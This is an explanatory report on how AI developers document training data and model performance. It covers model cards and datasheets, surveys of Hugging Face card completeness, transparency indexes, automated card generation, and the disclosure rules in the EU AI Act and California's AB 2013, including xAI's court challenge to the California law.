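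OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model "was trained on diverse datasets", which OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* similarly describes "a large-scale, diverse collection of data" covering a wide range of domains and types of media. This describes the variety of content but not which people, places and languages the data covers.

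OpenAI reports separate test results for one subgroup, users under 18. The tests check whether the model follows stricter rules for teenagers on subjects such as eating disorders and self-harm. They show that a developer can test a general-purpose model for a particular group of users, but they don't measure whether the model is as accurate for teenagers as for adults.

Google has disclosed more in some model cards and less in others. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025), Google DeepMind promised more information about training data than earlier cards had given. But the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers back to that card, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers them to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash. That last card, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, has no results by subgroup. It reports multilingual safety only as a change of 0.48 percentage points from the previous model, and doesn't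 give the score itself or name the languages.

### Safety tests and missing data

The new emphasis is well founded. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This ability could harm people who have never used the model, and the public needs to know about it more urgently than about the model's accuracy by age group.

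The companies had also promised this kind of disclosure. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to publish its models' capabilities, limits and suitable uses, and to be open about its risk assessments. Its summary of the commitments does not mention training data or results by subgroup.

A chatbot's wide range of uses also makes it hard to report error rates by group. The smile detector's developers could list four groups and four error rates. For a chatbot, the relevant groups may differ between legal and medical questions, and nobody could test every combination of user and task.

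These are reasons to add safety tests, but they don't explain why simple breakdowns are missing. Anthropic must have a score for each of the 42 languages to calculate the average, and printing them would take half a page. Developers could also ask a model the same questions in several dialects without knowing everything people will use it for.

The complaint about training data is harder to answer. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, lists Claude Fable 5's training data and methods as undisclosed, though it notes that the model came with a lengthy system card. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google no credit for disclosing which data from its own products it trains on. The stated purpose of the training data section has also narrowed. Mitchell and colleagues wanted it to give at least the distribution over groups, but Google's *Explore a model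 card* says it generally covers the types of data and how the developer cleaned and filtered them.

Developers have reasons not to describe their training data in full. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety for withholding details of how it had built the dataset. A detailed list of sources could also help authors and publishers sue them. A full breakdown by demographic group would be impossible for most web text, because few pages state the writer's age or ethnicity.

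This applies only weakly to languages, which a program can easily identify. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3's training text was 93% English by word count, and Meta published a breakdown by language for Llama 2 in 2023. A competitor would probably gain little from such figures, but they would help a buyer in Nigeria decide whether to test a model in Yoruba before relying on it.

Some details now appear in other documents, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a kind of document that EU law requires. Fixed fields can make omissions easier to notice than they would be in a general paragraph about diverse data. For Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that anyone can download, NVIDIA publishes a page with separate entries for how the developer collected and labelled the data. The page states that the training data covers more than 140 languages, but marks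 the labelling method and everything about the test data as "Undisclosed", so readers can see what to ask Google.

### What else the cards omit

The gaps also appear in cards for smaller models. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared model cards with what developers should explain under ethical guidelines. They drew 43 requirements from 26 guidelines, three documentation templates, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. The cards mostly covered what models can do and how reliable they are, and tended to leave out fairness, users' autonomy and explainability (whether people can understand why a model gave a particular answer).

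All ten cards had some information about the quality of the data, the training process or the results. But practical descriptions of the factors that affect accuracy seemed rare, even though the original template has a part for them. Without these descriptions, a reader has little idea which subgroups to worry about. Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that the template may partly explain the ethical gaps, because it covers ethical considerations vaguely and near the end.

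The sample had only ten cards, and five came from a list of cards that earlier studies had praised, so ordinary cards may well be worse. The team also recorded only whether a card mentioned a subject, which means one sentence about training data could count as much as a full breakdown. Larger surveys better show how often developers leave parts of a card empty.

IBM's FactSheets cover a whole AI service, which may combine several models with other software. The supplier knows what the service is for. Puhlfürß and colleagues found that, of the three templates, only FactSheets included a question about how the supplier will keep the system accurate over time, for example when its users change.

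This approach could solve part of the problem with general-purpose models. The developer of a language model cannot test it for every use, but a hospital supplier that turns it into an assistant for diabetes patients knows roughly who those patients are. The supplier could test the assistant's answers by age, language and reading level, and publish the results. But if the assistant did badly in Bengali, the supplier would want to know how much Bengali was in the model's training data, and only the developer could provide that information.

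## How completely datasheets and cards are filled in

Most surveys of documentation use Hugging Face, because anyone can download the cards there. The site suggests templates for model cards and for dataset cards, which are shorter than datasheets, but developers can leave them blank. A much larger share of models has a card now than in 2022, but many of the newer cards contain little, and software generated many of them.

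### The first counts

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a card. It gives this share as 44.2%, although its two totals work out at 42.8%. Popular models were far more likely to have a card, so models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

They then searched the cards for keywords that mark each section. These are the percentages of cards that had some text in it:

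| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3 | 81 |
| Limitations | 17.4 | 39 |
| Evaluation | 15.4 | 47 |
| Citation | 14.4 | 67 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0 | 9 |

Only about 7% of all models, including those without a card, had a section on limitations, and about 7% had one on evaluation. Among cards, both sections became rarer over time, while training sections became more common.

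The sections that developers did write often left out information about subgroups that a buyer would want. Only 30.1% of the limitations sections, or about one in 20 of all cards, mentioned limits of the data, such as bias or narrow coverage. Evaluation sections tended to give one average for the whole test set instead of results by subgroup.

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets as of March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a card file, but nearly half of the files were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any text. Those datasets accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% of cards had something in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads.

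One of the five sections, "considerations for using the data", covers social impact, biases and limitations. It made up only 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards, although 86% of those cards had every section filled in. The creators of popular datasets therefore usually wrote something about bias and limitations, but kept it very short. Some later papers wrongly quote the 2.1% as the share of cards that had this section filled in.

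### More cards, with less in them

In August 2025, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg reported in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* that 67.0% of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face had a card. The share was almost the same that December, when Bajcsy and Keyrouz found that 753,881 of 2,305,649 models (32.7%) had no card.

Software probably accounts for much of the increase since 2022. Many models on the site are modified versions of other models, and the tools people use to make them can also write a card. Laufer and colleagues found that a modified model's card was, on average, about half as long as the original's. About 30% of modified models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

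Bajcsy and Keyrouz also counted the words in nearly 1.6 million cards, leaving out very common ones such as "the". The two most frequent were "information" and "needed", and "optional" came fourth. Hugging Face's standard template puts the phrase "More Information Needed" in its blank fields and marks some headings as optional. Developers probably left most of the template blank in many cards, so the number of cards overstates how much they have documented.

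Surveys of model cards disagree about how often the cards cover evaluation. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them, whereas Liang and colleagues had earlier found an evaluation section in only 15.4%. The newer sample was small and chosen to span different kinds of model. Its cards also used 947 different section names, including 52 for evaluation alone, so a keyword search can easily miss results under an unusual heading. About 60% of the 100 cards mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially.

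On a larger scale, *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) scored 123,013 model cards and 6,481 dataset cards from August 2025. A language model sorted each card's text into standard fields and rated its confidence in each entry. A missing field scored 0, an entry scored between 0.25 and 1 depending on the confidence rating, and a field that did not apply scored 1. The model cards contained almost nothing on safety or ethics and few performance figures. The dataset cards were more complete but still weak on privacy, legal questions and limitations.

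Datasets with crowdsourced labels tended to have less complete cards (a correlation of −0.38), although these are the datasets where readers most need to know who the annotators were and what they were paid. The sample included only models and datasets linked to a research paper, so cards for other models and datasets may well be worse. The scoring is also generous on bias, giving a card full marks if the language model classifies bias as not applicable.

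None of these surveys checked whether the cards were accurate. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 500 models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, using nearly 80,000 human annotations. About 88% of the models' developers had overstated performance in the card. They may have done so unintentionally, because models usually do worse on text unlike the examples they were tested on, but anyone who chose a model by its card would still have expected too much of it. About 80% of the models also lacked detailed information on the model, its training and its evaluation.

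### What the large developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in the December 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*).

Training data was one of the weakest subjects. Of the index's 100 questions, 34 concern what goes into a model, and 20 of those are about data. The median company scored 6 out of 34. Midjourney and Mistral scored 0, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic scored at most 3. IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall, so a company can disclose nearly all of this information and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses and does not compete to have the most capable model, so it may have risked less by disclosing.

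The drop from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much companies cut back on disclosure. Only nine questions stayed the same between the two editions, and some of the 55 new ones were deliberately stricter. In 2024 all 14 companies wrote their own reports, in which many published facts for the first time. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers had to search public sources for information on the other six. Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

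The data questions cover the five largest sources of each type of data, how users learn that a company trains on their conversations, what data workers earn, and which languages the text is in. None covers the age, sex, ethnicity or home country of the people the data describes. A company could therefore score 100 without publishing how its data is distributed across groups, which Mitchell and colleagues wanted as a minimum.

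For some companies, Mamirov and colleagues got very different results from those of the Stanford index. They scored 50 models with software that searched the web for each item in their framework. Three language models then voted on whether the information was detailed, superficial or absent. This cost less than $3 in total. xAI was among the highest-scoring developers, with about 80%, but its score on the Stanford index was 14, the joint lowest.

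The scores differ mainly because they count different things. Safety tests and severe risks make up 45% of the marks in Mamirov and colleagues' framework, while the training data and its processing make up 13%. Wan and colleagues also require specifics, such as named data sources, whereas a language model might rate a general description as detailed. The teams also looked at different documents, since the Stanford index covers xAI's Grok 3 and Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for the later Grok 4.1.

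### Metadata that software can read

Because 100 cards use 947 section names, a program cannot easily find, for example, all the Yoruba speech datasets available for commercial use. Croissant, a format that the engineering consortium MLCommons released in 2024, solves this by giving each fact a fixed field in a machine-readable file. It also describes a dataset's files and columns so that a program can load the data.

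Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *CroissantMiner*, work with 30 of its fields. Ten are core fields, such as the dataset's name, creator, licence and language. The other 20 belong to the responsible-AI extension, which covers much of the same ground as a datasheet. Creators can use them to record:

- how and when they collected the data, and what is missing from it
- how they cleaned it
- who labelled it, and how
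- whether it contains sensitive personal information
- its known biases, limitations and likely social impact
- what it is suitable for, and who will maintain it

Three large platforms, Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, support Croissant. In 2024 its designers reported that the platforms supporting it held hundreds of thousands of datasets, and Hugging Face alone now has more than 500,000 public ones. But a platform can generate only part of the record automatically, because software can read a table's column names from the file but not how the creators found the people in it. So the number of datasets with a completed responsible-AI section is probably far smaller.

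NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, is trying to make dataset documentation more complete. For 2026, it required a responsible-AI file in Croissant format with every dataset submission. Researchers need publications, so this is a stronger incentive than an optional template. The requirement also makes submission harder. In a survey after the 2025 conference, 16% of authors in the datasets track reported trouble with their submission, mostly over where to host the data and how to produce the Croissant file.

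The requirement takes effect when researchers submit a paper, usually after they have finished collecting data. A team that knows about it in advance could still plan for the questions.

### Cards written by software

Much of the missing information already exists in research papers. Arda and colleagues examined 602 papers about datasets, mostly popular ones, and found that the average paper contained the information for 19 of the 30 fields. More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations and suitable uses, but fewer than a quarter gave collection dates. Several teams have therefore tried using language models to move this information into cards. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues built a card-writing system as well as their completeness score. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second project from the same group, tested ten language models on the task.

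| Project | Input | Steps | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaQE-CG | A paper and its Hugging Face page | A language model searches for each field in up to ten rounds, then fills gaps from similar cards | For dataset cards, 4.5 out of 5 from language models, but 3.3 and 2.7 from two groups of people |
| MetaGAI | A paper | A language model writes the card | 70% of the fields in a reference dataset card, and 79% in a reference model card |
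| CroissantMiner | A paper | A language model fills in all 30 fields at once, and a program checks the format | An average score of 0.71 out of 1 |

Two language models acting as judges preferred AdaQE-CG's dataset cards to cards that human annotators prepared, which they scored 4.3. People disagreed and scored the human-prepared cards 3.6 and 3.7. The people's view deserves more weight here, partly because one of the two models had also written AdaQE-CG's cards.

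The step that fills gaps from similar cards is risky. The system never copies a developer's name or contact details, but it will infer intended uses, limitations and ethical considerations from similar models or datasets. In one published example, this step even supplied the licence, which is a legal fact about one particular model. It could likewise add a plausible claim to a new speech dataset's card that the dataset has too few older speakers, because other speech datasets had that problem, even if nobody had checked the speakers' ages.

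In the *MetaGAI* tests, cards written by language models covered technical facts better than ethics. Averaged over all ten models, the cards included fewer than half of the reference entries on subjects such as ethical considerations and maintenance. Completeness was also a poor guide to quality. One model filled in 73% of the model-card fields, close to the best model's 79%, but scored 3.9 for quality against the best model's 4.5. Language models had also written the reference cards, and the best model had helped select the evidence for them, which may have given it an advantage. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating such cards as drafts for a person to check.

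CroissantMiner prompts its language model to leave a field empty if the paper lacks the answer, which is much safer than borrowing one from other datasets. When people checked a set of drafts, about 17% of their ratings identified a fault. Of those faults, 43% were incomplete answers and only 10% were invented ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the best score by reading the whole paper in one pass. Splitting the work among several steps or agents made the results worse.

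Newer models will probably extract more, but they cannot extract information that a paper leaves out. People checked 102 papers by hand and found no answer for 36% of the responsible-AI fields.

### What automation gains and loses

The case for automatic cards is strongest for datasets and models that already exist, such as BookCorpus, where it is too late to change the data collection. A draft based on the paper is much more useful than a blank template. Automation also suits facts that a program can measure, such as carbon emissions. Liang and colleagues found few environmental sections, and about 85% of them came from two model-building tools that record emissions.

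The case is weaker for new datasets, because each creator can document their own and no central team has to do it. Arda and colleagues argue that people cannot keep up by hand, since Hugging Face gained more than 32,000 datasets a month in 2025. When a Hugging Face employee wrote model cards for an experiment by Liang and colleagues, each took about 40 minutes. At that rate, writing 32,000 cards a month would occupy more than 130 people full-time. But each creator would spend only 40 minutes on a card, or perhaps a few hours on a full datasheet, which is little compared with the work of collecting a good dataset.

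Generating cards automatically also removes the reflection that Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to prompt. Suppose the contractor for the benefits helpline had kept to its plan of recruiting through an app with few older users, published a paper describing "a diverse range of speakers", and let a language model write the card. The card would repeat that phrase and score well for faithfulness, which measures agreement with the paper, but the city would still not know that hardly any speakers were over 65.

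A complete Croissant file would not necessarily help either. The contractor could truthfully fill in all 30 fields with entries such as English for the language, an app for the collection method and "may contain demographic biases" for biases. The extension has a field for the demographics of annotators, but none specifically for how many people in the data belong to each subgroup. A careful creator can put those numbers under biases or limitations, but the completeness score would be almost the same if the entry were vague.

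Scores of this kind can discourage honesty. On Zhang, Sattari and colleagues' index, a blank field gets nothing and a vague sentence gets at least a quarter of a mark, so a creator who doesn't know the speakers' ages scores higher by writing something general. Google's Data Cards handle this better because they let creators say what they don't know.

Software could be more useful if the contractor first asked each speaker's age and recorded it with the audio. A program could then calculate the age distribution, compare it with the city's records of callers, and warn the contractor of any mismatch while it is still recruiting. The program could also fill in the licence, the file sizes and the number of duplicates. The contractor would still have to decide, before the first recording, whom the data should represent and what to ask the speakers to agree to.

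## Laws that require developers to describe their training data

Filling in a card on Hugging Face is voluntary, but two laws now require many developers to publish information about their training data. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, has applied to new models since August 2025. California's AB 2013, which covers generative AI, took effect in January 2026. Both laws apply to chatbots and image generators, but not to most of the systems that prompted the calls for diverse data, such as programs that only classify faces or skin lesions.

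### The EU's six-page form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the model. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) that the summary's stated aim is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. The summary should be broad in scope but need not be technically detailed. Open models that anyone can download are not exempt.

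Providers must use a six-page template, which the Commission's AI Office published on 24 July 2025, nine days before the requirement took effect. The first of its three parts identifies the provider and the model, and gives the types and approximate amount of data. The second and longest part covers six kinds of source: public datasets, private datasets, web pages, users' data, synthetic data and other sources. The third part deals with illegal content and with copyright holders who have opted out of data mining.

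The form lets providers give very rough answers about quantity. For text, a provider picks one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a factor of 10,000. Open Future, an advocacy group, wanted precise figures instead (*5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, 2025).

The form requires more detail about websites. Providers must name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content they took from each, though small companies can list fewer. Researchers could use this list to estimate which countries' websites a model learned from, much as Shankar and colleagues used web addresses to locate pictures. But the list leaves out the many small websites that may supply much of the text in a less common language.

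The Commission has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public in California. It includes free systems, and those released as far back as January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy, sets out twelve topics:

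1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range
4. the types of data points, or of labels
5. whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate consumer information
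9. whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

The law counts testing and fine-tuning as training, so the summary should also cover test data. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law has no exemption for small companies.

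Earlier drafts of the law were stricter. According to Shen and colleagues, legislators responded to industry objections about vague terms and trade secrets by replacing "a description" with a high-level summary, letting developers give the amount of data as a range, and restricting the law to generative AI. Some developers may read the new wording as allowing one summary of all their datasets together, which the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup says would arguably be contrary to the law's purpose. A list of owners is less useful if readers cannot tell which dataset each one supplied.

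The law names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty. A legislative committee expected the state to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, and the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance and enforce the law, according to Popular AI. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on how a court counted violations, such as by model or by customer. Individuals can sue too, but Shen and colleagues note that plaintiffs must have lost money because of the missing disclosure and cannot collect penalties.

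### What survives from the datasheet

Both laws cover some of the same ground as a datasheet:

| Datasheet question | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | Yes, including the largest websites | Yes, sources or owners |
| Why did you choose it? | No general question | Yes, how it serves the system's purpose |
| What did you remove or change? | Mainly illegal content and material whose owners opted out | Yes, with the reason |
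| Does it contain personal information? | Mainly whether it includes users' data | Yes |
| Did people consent? | No | No |
| Who labelled it, and for what pay? | No | Only the types of label |
| Who is in it, and in what proportions? | Room to describe languages and regions, but no shares required | No |
| What should nobody use it for? | No | No |

The two laws best preserve the questions about where data came from and who owns it. Neither requires a developer to report how many people from each subgroup are in the data, or to compare the data with the population that will use the model.

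Suppose a voice assistant developer buys the 500 recordings that the helpline contractor originally planned to make, in which only 15 speakers are over 65. The developer could truthfully write in its California summary that it licensed speech recordings containing personal information and removed the low-quality ones. It could add in its EU summary that the speakers use English. An older person choosing an assistant would learn nothing about the speakers' ages from either summary.

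### Smaller developers published first

The most systematic check of compliance with the EU rule predates the Commission's enforcement powers. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They then looked at less prominent developers and had found four summaries by 20 January:

- SmolLM3, a small language model from Hugging Face
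- Apertus, a family of language models from a Swiss research initiative
- Bielik, a Polish language model from the open project SpeakLeash
- Bria 3.2, from the company Bria AI

They also assessed a document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Its structure resembled the template, but Microsoft had not presented it as the summary that EU law requires.

To score the documents, they divided the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider had given its contact details. A document earned 0, half a point or a full point on each check, weighted by the check's importance. They grouped the results into two scores, transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). They counted optional fields, which rewarded providers for volunteering information, but excluded fields that did not apply to a model. One person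 scored each document and another verified the result.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The grades are only a rough guide. Blankvoort and colleagues say the overall score is the average of the scores for each part of the document, but averaging the published figures gives different totals. For usefulness, SmolLM3 would get 70% and Bielik 83%, which reverses their order. Phi-4 comes last either way, and it deserves to. In the part about public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information, and it left out the part about users' data.

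A provider can also score high without disclosing much. Bria AI trains only on licensed data, for which the template requires relatively little detail, so it could get full marks on its data sources without revealing who appears in its pictures.

SpeakLeash came closest to describing whom its data represents. In an optional comments field, it said that its data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources, and that it included the Wikipedias in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland. But SpeakLeash's model, Bielik, is a modified version of a Mistral model, and Mistral had not published a summary, so readers could not find out what data the original model was trained on.

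In a later article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue that if small teams can complete the form, well-funded companies can too. The comparison is not quite fair, because a team that uses a few well-known public datasets has less to describe than a company with many private contracts. But large companies have far more staff to do the work, and a complicated set of sources doesn't explain publishing no summary at all.

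### What the largest developers published

By December 2025, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had each released new models in the EU with only a short passage about training data. Mistral described its dataset as "encompassing multiple languages and geographies" without naming any. All three companies had signed a voluntary code of practice that acknowledges the duty to publish a summary of training data. Open Future suspected that each was waiting for another to publish first. Blankvoort and colleagues suggested that the companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty existed but the Commission could not enforce it. Anthropic has since published an EU summary for Claude Opus 5.

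The largest developers responded sooner to California's law, though mostly in general terms. OpenAI posted a short document describing the data for its systems as a mixture of public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative services, including those in advertising, YouTube and Gemini. Google acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to cover every topic, including how it acquires and processes data.

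Shen and colleagues judged none of the three specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, adds that nobody could use such documents to compare how different training datasets might affect particular populations. A company-wide statement makes this worse, because a customer comparing two of Google's services would read the same description for both.

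### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it posted a general summary of its own training data, but argued that full compliance would require it to reveal more. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives a detailed account of the case. xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued, and made three claims:

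- The law takes xAI's trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.
- It forces xAI to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.
- It is too vague, because it does not define words such as "dataset".

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but said xAI had not identified anything distinctive about its own. The company had written mostly about AI companies in general and had acknowledged that many of them use overlapping datasets. He also noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

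xAI's speech claim was its strongest. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. American governments can regulate commercial speech more freely than other speech, but the rules must still be no more extensive than necessary. There was too little evidence yet to decide whether AB 2013 passes this test. Bernal therefore saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this claim, but an injunction requires a likelihood of winning.

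xAI argued that the law was really aimed at biased datasets, citing complaints about their "implicit and explicit biases". Bernal replied in his ruling that this language came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from the law or any legislator. His view that the law simply informs consumers makes the law easier to defend, but gives little help to anyone who wants to read it as requiring developers to report who is in their data.

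xAI appealed, and in May 2026 it told the appeals court that the ruling was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied in July that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where biases or limitations might come from. The court heard both sides on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force in the meantime.

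The appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but the court's reasoning could affect other laws. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, warn that if xAI's speech argument succeeds, companies could use it against every other state law on AI transparency. Their organisation filed a brief supporting California.

### Describing the data and letting someone see it

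Even a complete summary may not be suited to judging whether data is representative. Shen and colleagues divide data transparency into levels and match each aim to the lowest level that would achieve it. The table gives one example for each level.

| Level | What the developer provides | Example of an aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Sources, size and processing | Knowing whether the data contains personal information |
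| 1b. Supply chain | How people collected the data, on what terms and for what pay | Choosing a product whose data workers got fair pay |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes-or-no answer about whether a given document is in the data | Finding out whether a model trained on one's own book |
| 2b. Subset access | Part of the data | Judging whether the data is representative, if the sample is random and large enough |
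| 2c. Full access | All the data | Judging the same thing without relying on a sample |

They use "specification gap" to mean the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what its disclosures make possible. Both laws require only descriptions of the data. These can show that a developer used varied sources, but an auditor needs a sample or the whole dataset to judge how well the data represents a group of customers or society.

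A description of training data would be more informative if it gave the share of text in each language, as Meta did for Llama 2. Someone with access to the data could check these figures using a fairly small sample. A random sample of 10,000 documents would include about ten in a language that makes up 0.1% of the data, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in 10,000. If the sample contained exactly ten, the 95% confidence interval for the language's true share would be 0.05% to 0.18%.

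The auditor would have to choose the documents, because a developer could pick unusually varied ones. A sample also can't reveal what nobody recorded, such as the ages of the people who wrote the web pages.

Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the difficulty of making developers comply and of checking what they write. A regulator who can only query the finished model has little chance of catching a false summary, because a model can learn from a document without repeating it, and its answers don't show whether people consented to the use of their data or what the annotators earned. Few government agencies have the experts to investigate. The EU is better placed to enforce its rules than California because it has a standard form, an office in charge and large fines. California lets developers use any format, which makes omissions harder to notice.

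Orr doubts that more detail about datasets' contents would be enough, because a list of contents does not show why developers chose that material. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, but outsiders do not know how the crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Orr cites research showing that such choices can overrepresent older, well-linked, English-language institutions. A developer could disclose every website it used without disclosing the rule that led its crawler to favour those sites.

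AB 2013 does require developers to give some reasons, including how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned them. But a developer can answer with a phrase like "to improve quality", and its real reasons are even harder to check than its sources. Orr also observes that people usually write documentation afterwards and make improvised decisions look like an orderly plan. Reading the datasheet's questions before collecting data, as Gebru and colleagues advise, would help, but neither law requires a developer to write anything until it releases the model.

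### Secrecy, cost and lawsuits

xAI defends limited disclosure on grounds of secrecy, and told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Open Future argues that all the large developers train on nearly the same public web pages, so complete summaries would reveal no important secrets. Both could be partly right. Developers may start with similar pages but filter and mix them differently, and neither law requires them to disclose the exact mix. Leaving out the mix protects developers' secrets, but readers need the proportions to judge whom the data represents.

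*California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* (Pillsbury, 2024) notes that AB 2013 doesn't explicitly let developers leave out trade secrets, but doesn't override existing trade secret protections either. An explicit exception might reassure developers, but they could use it to leave out almost everything unless someone checked whether each claim of secrecy was justified.

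The objection about cost depends on how much detail a law requires. California has also considered AB 412, a separate bill that would require developers to identify the registered copyrighted works in their training data. A June 2026 article on Techdirt calls this practically impossible because the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works. This is a strong objection to requiring a list of individual works, but it is a weak objection to requiring the summaries, since small teams have managed to write them.

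The risk of being sued is probably the strongest reason developers withhold details of their training data. Many companies train on work without the copyright owners' permission, and according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, people commonly cite the threat of lawsuits to explain why developers now publish less about their data. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer may therefore rationally prefer to break the disclosure rule and risk its penalty, which is smaller than the potential cost of a lawsuit. Larger fines, like those in the EU, make this less attractive.

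Legislators could also separate rules about the sources and ownership of training data from rules about which languages and countries it represents. Both laws are largely about sources and ownership, the facts most likely to lead to a lawsuit. A table of languages or countries would give copyright holders almost nothing to sue over, and users would learn much more from it about whom a model is likely to serve well.

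### Hospital software and federal purchasing

One US rule requires developers to describe who is represented in their training data. Since January 2025, companies that want federal certification for health-record software have had to provide 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply with it, such as a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. Much like a model card, the attributes give hospital staff the tool's intended use, uses to avoid, and test results. They also cover who was eligible for inclusion in the training data, how demographically representative the data is, and how relevant it is to the places where hospitals will use the tool.

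The rule covers only certified software and does not require companies to make the information public. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing these requirements as part of a broad cut to its certification rules.

Federal purchasing has moved toward more documentation, but with a different aim. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December 2025 to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI" tells agencies to ask suppliers of language models for model, system or data cards. The guidance does not require a demographic breakdown of the training data or test results by subgroup. An agency could therefore accept a document like OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which has one sentence about training data.

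## Whether documentation changes how data is collected

Laws and purchasing rules increasingly require documentation, but it can make data more varied only if it changes what people do. Someone making a dataset has to read the questions, notice a problem, decide to fix it, and have the money and authority to collect different data. Small studies have tested whether people read the questions and notice problems, and they offer slight evidence about whether people decide to fix them. No published study, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have compared the data teams collected with documentation to the data similar teams collected without it.

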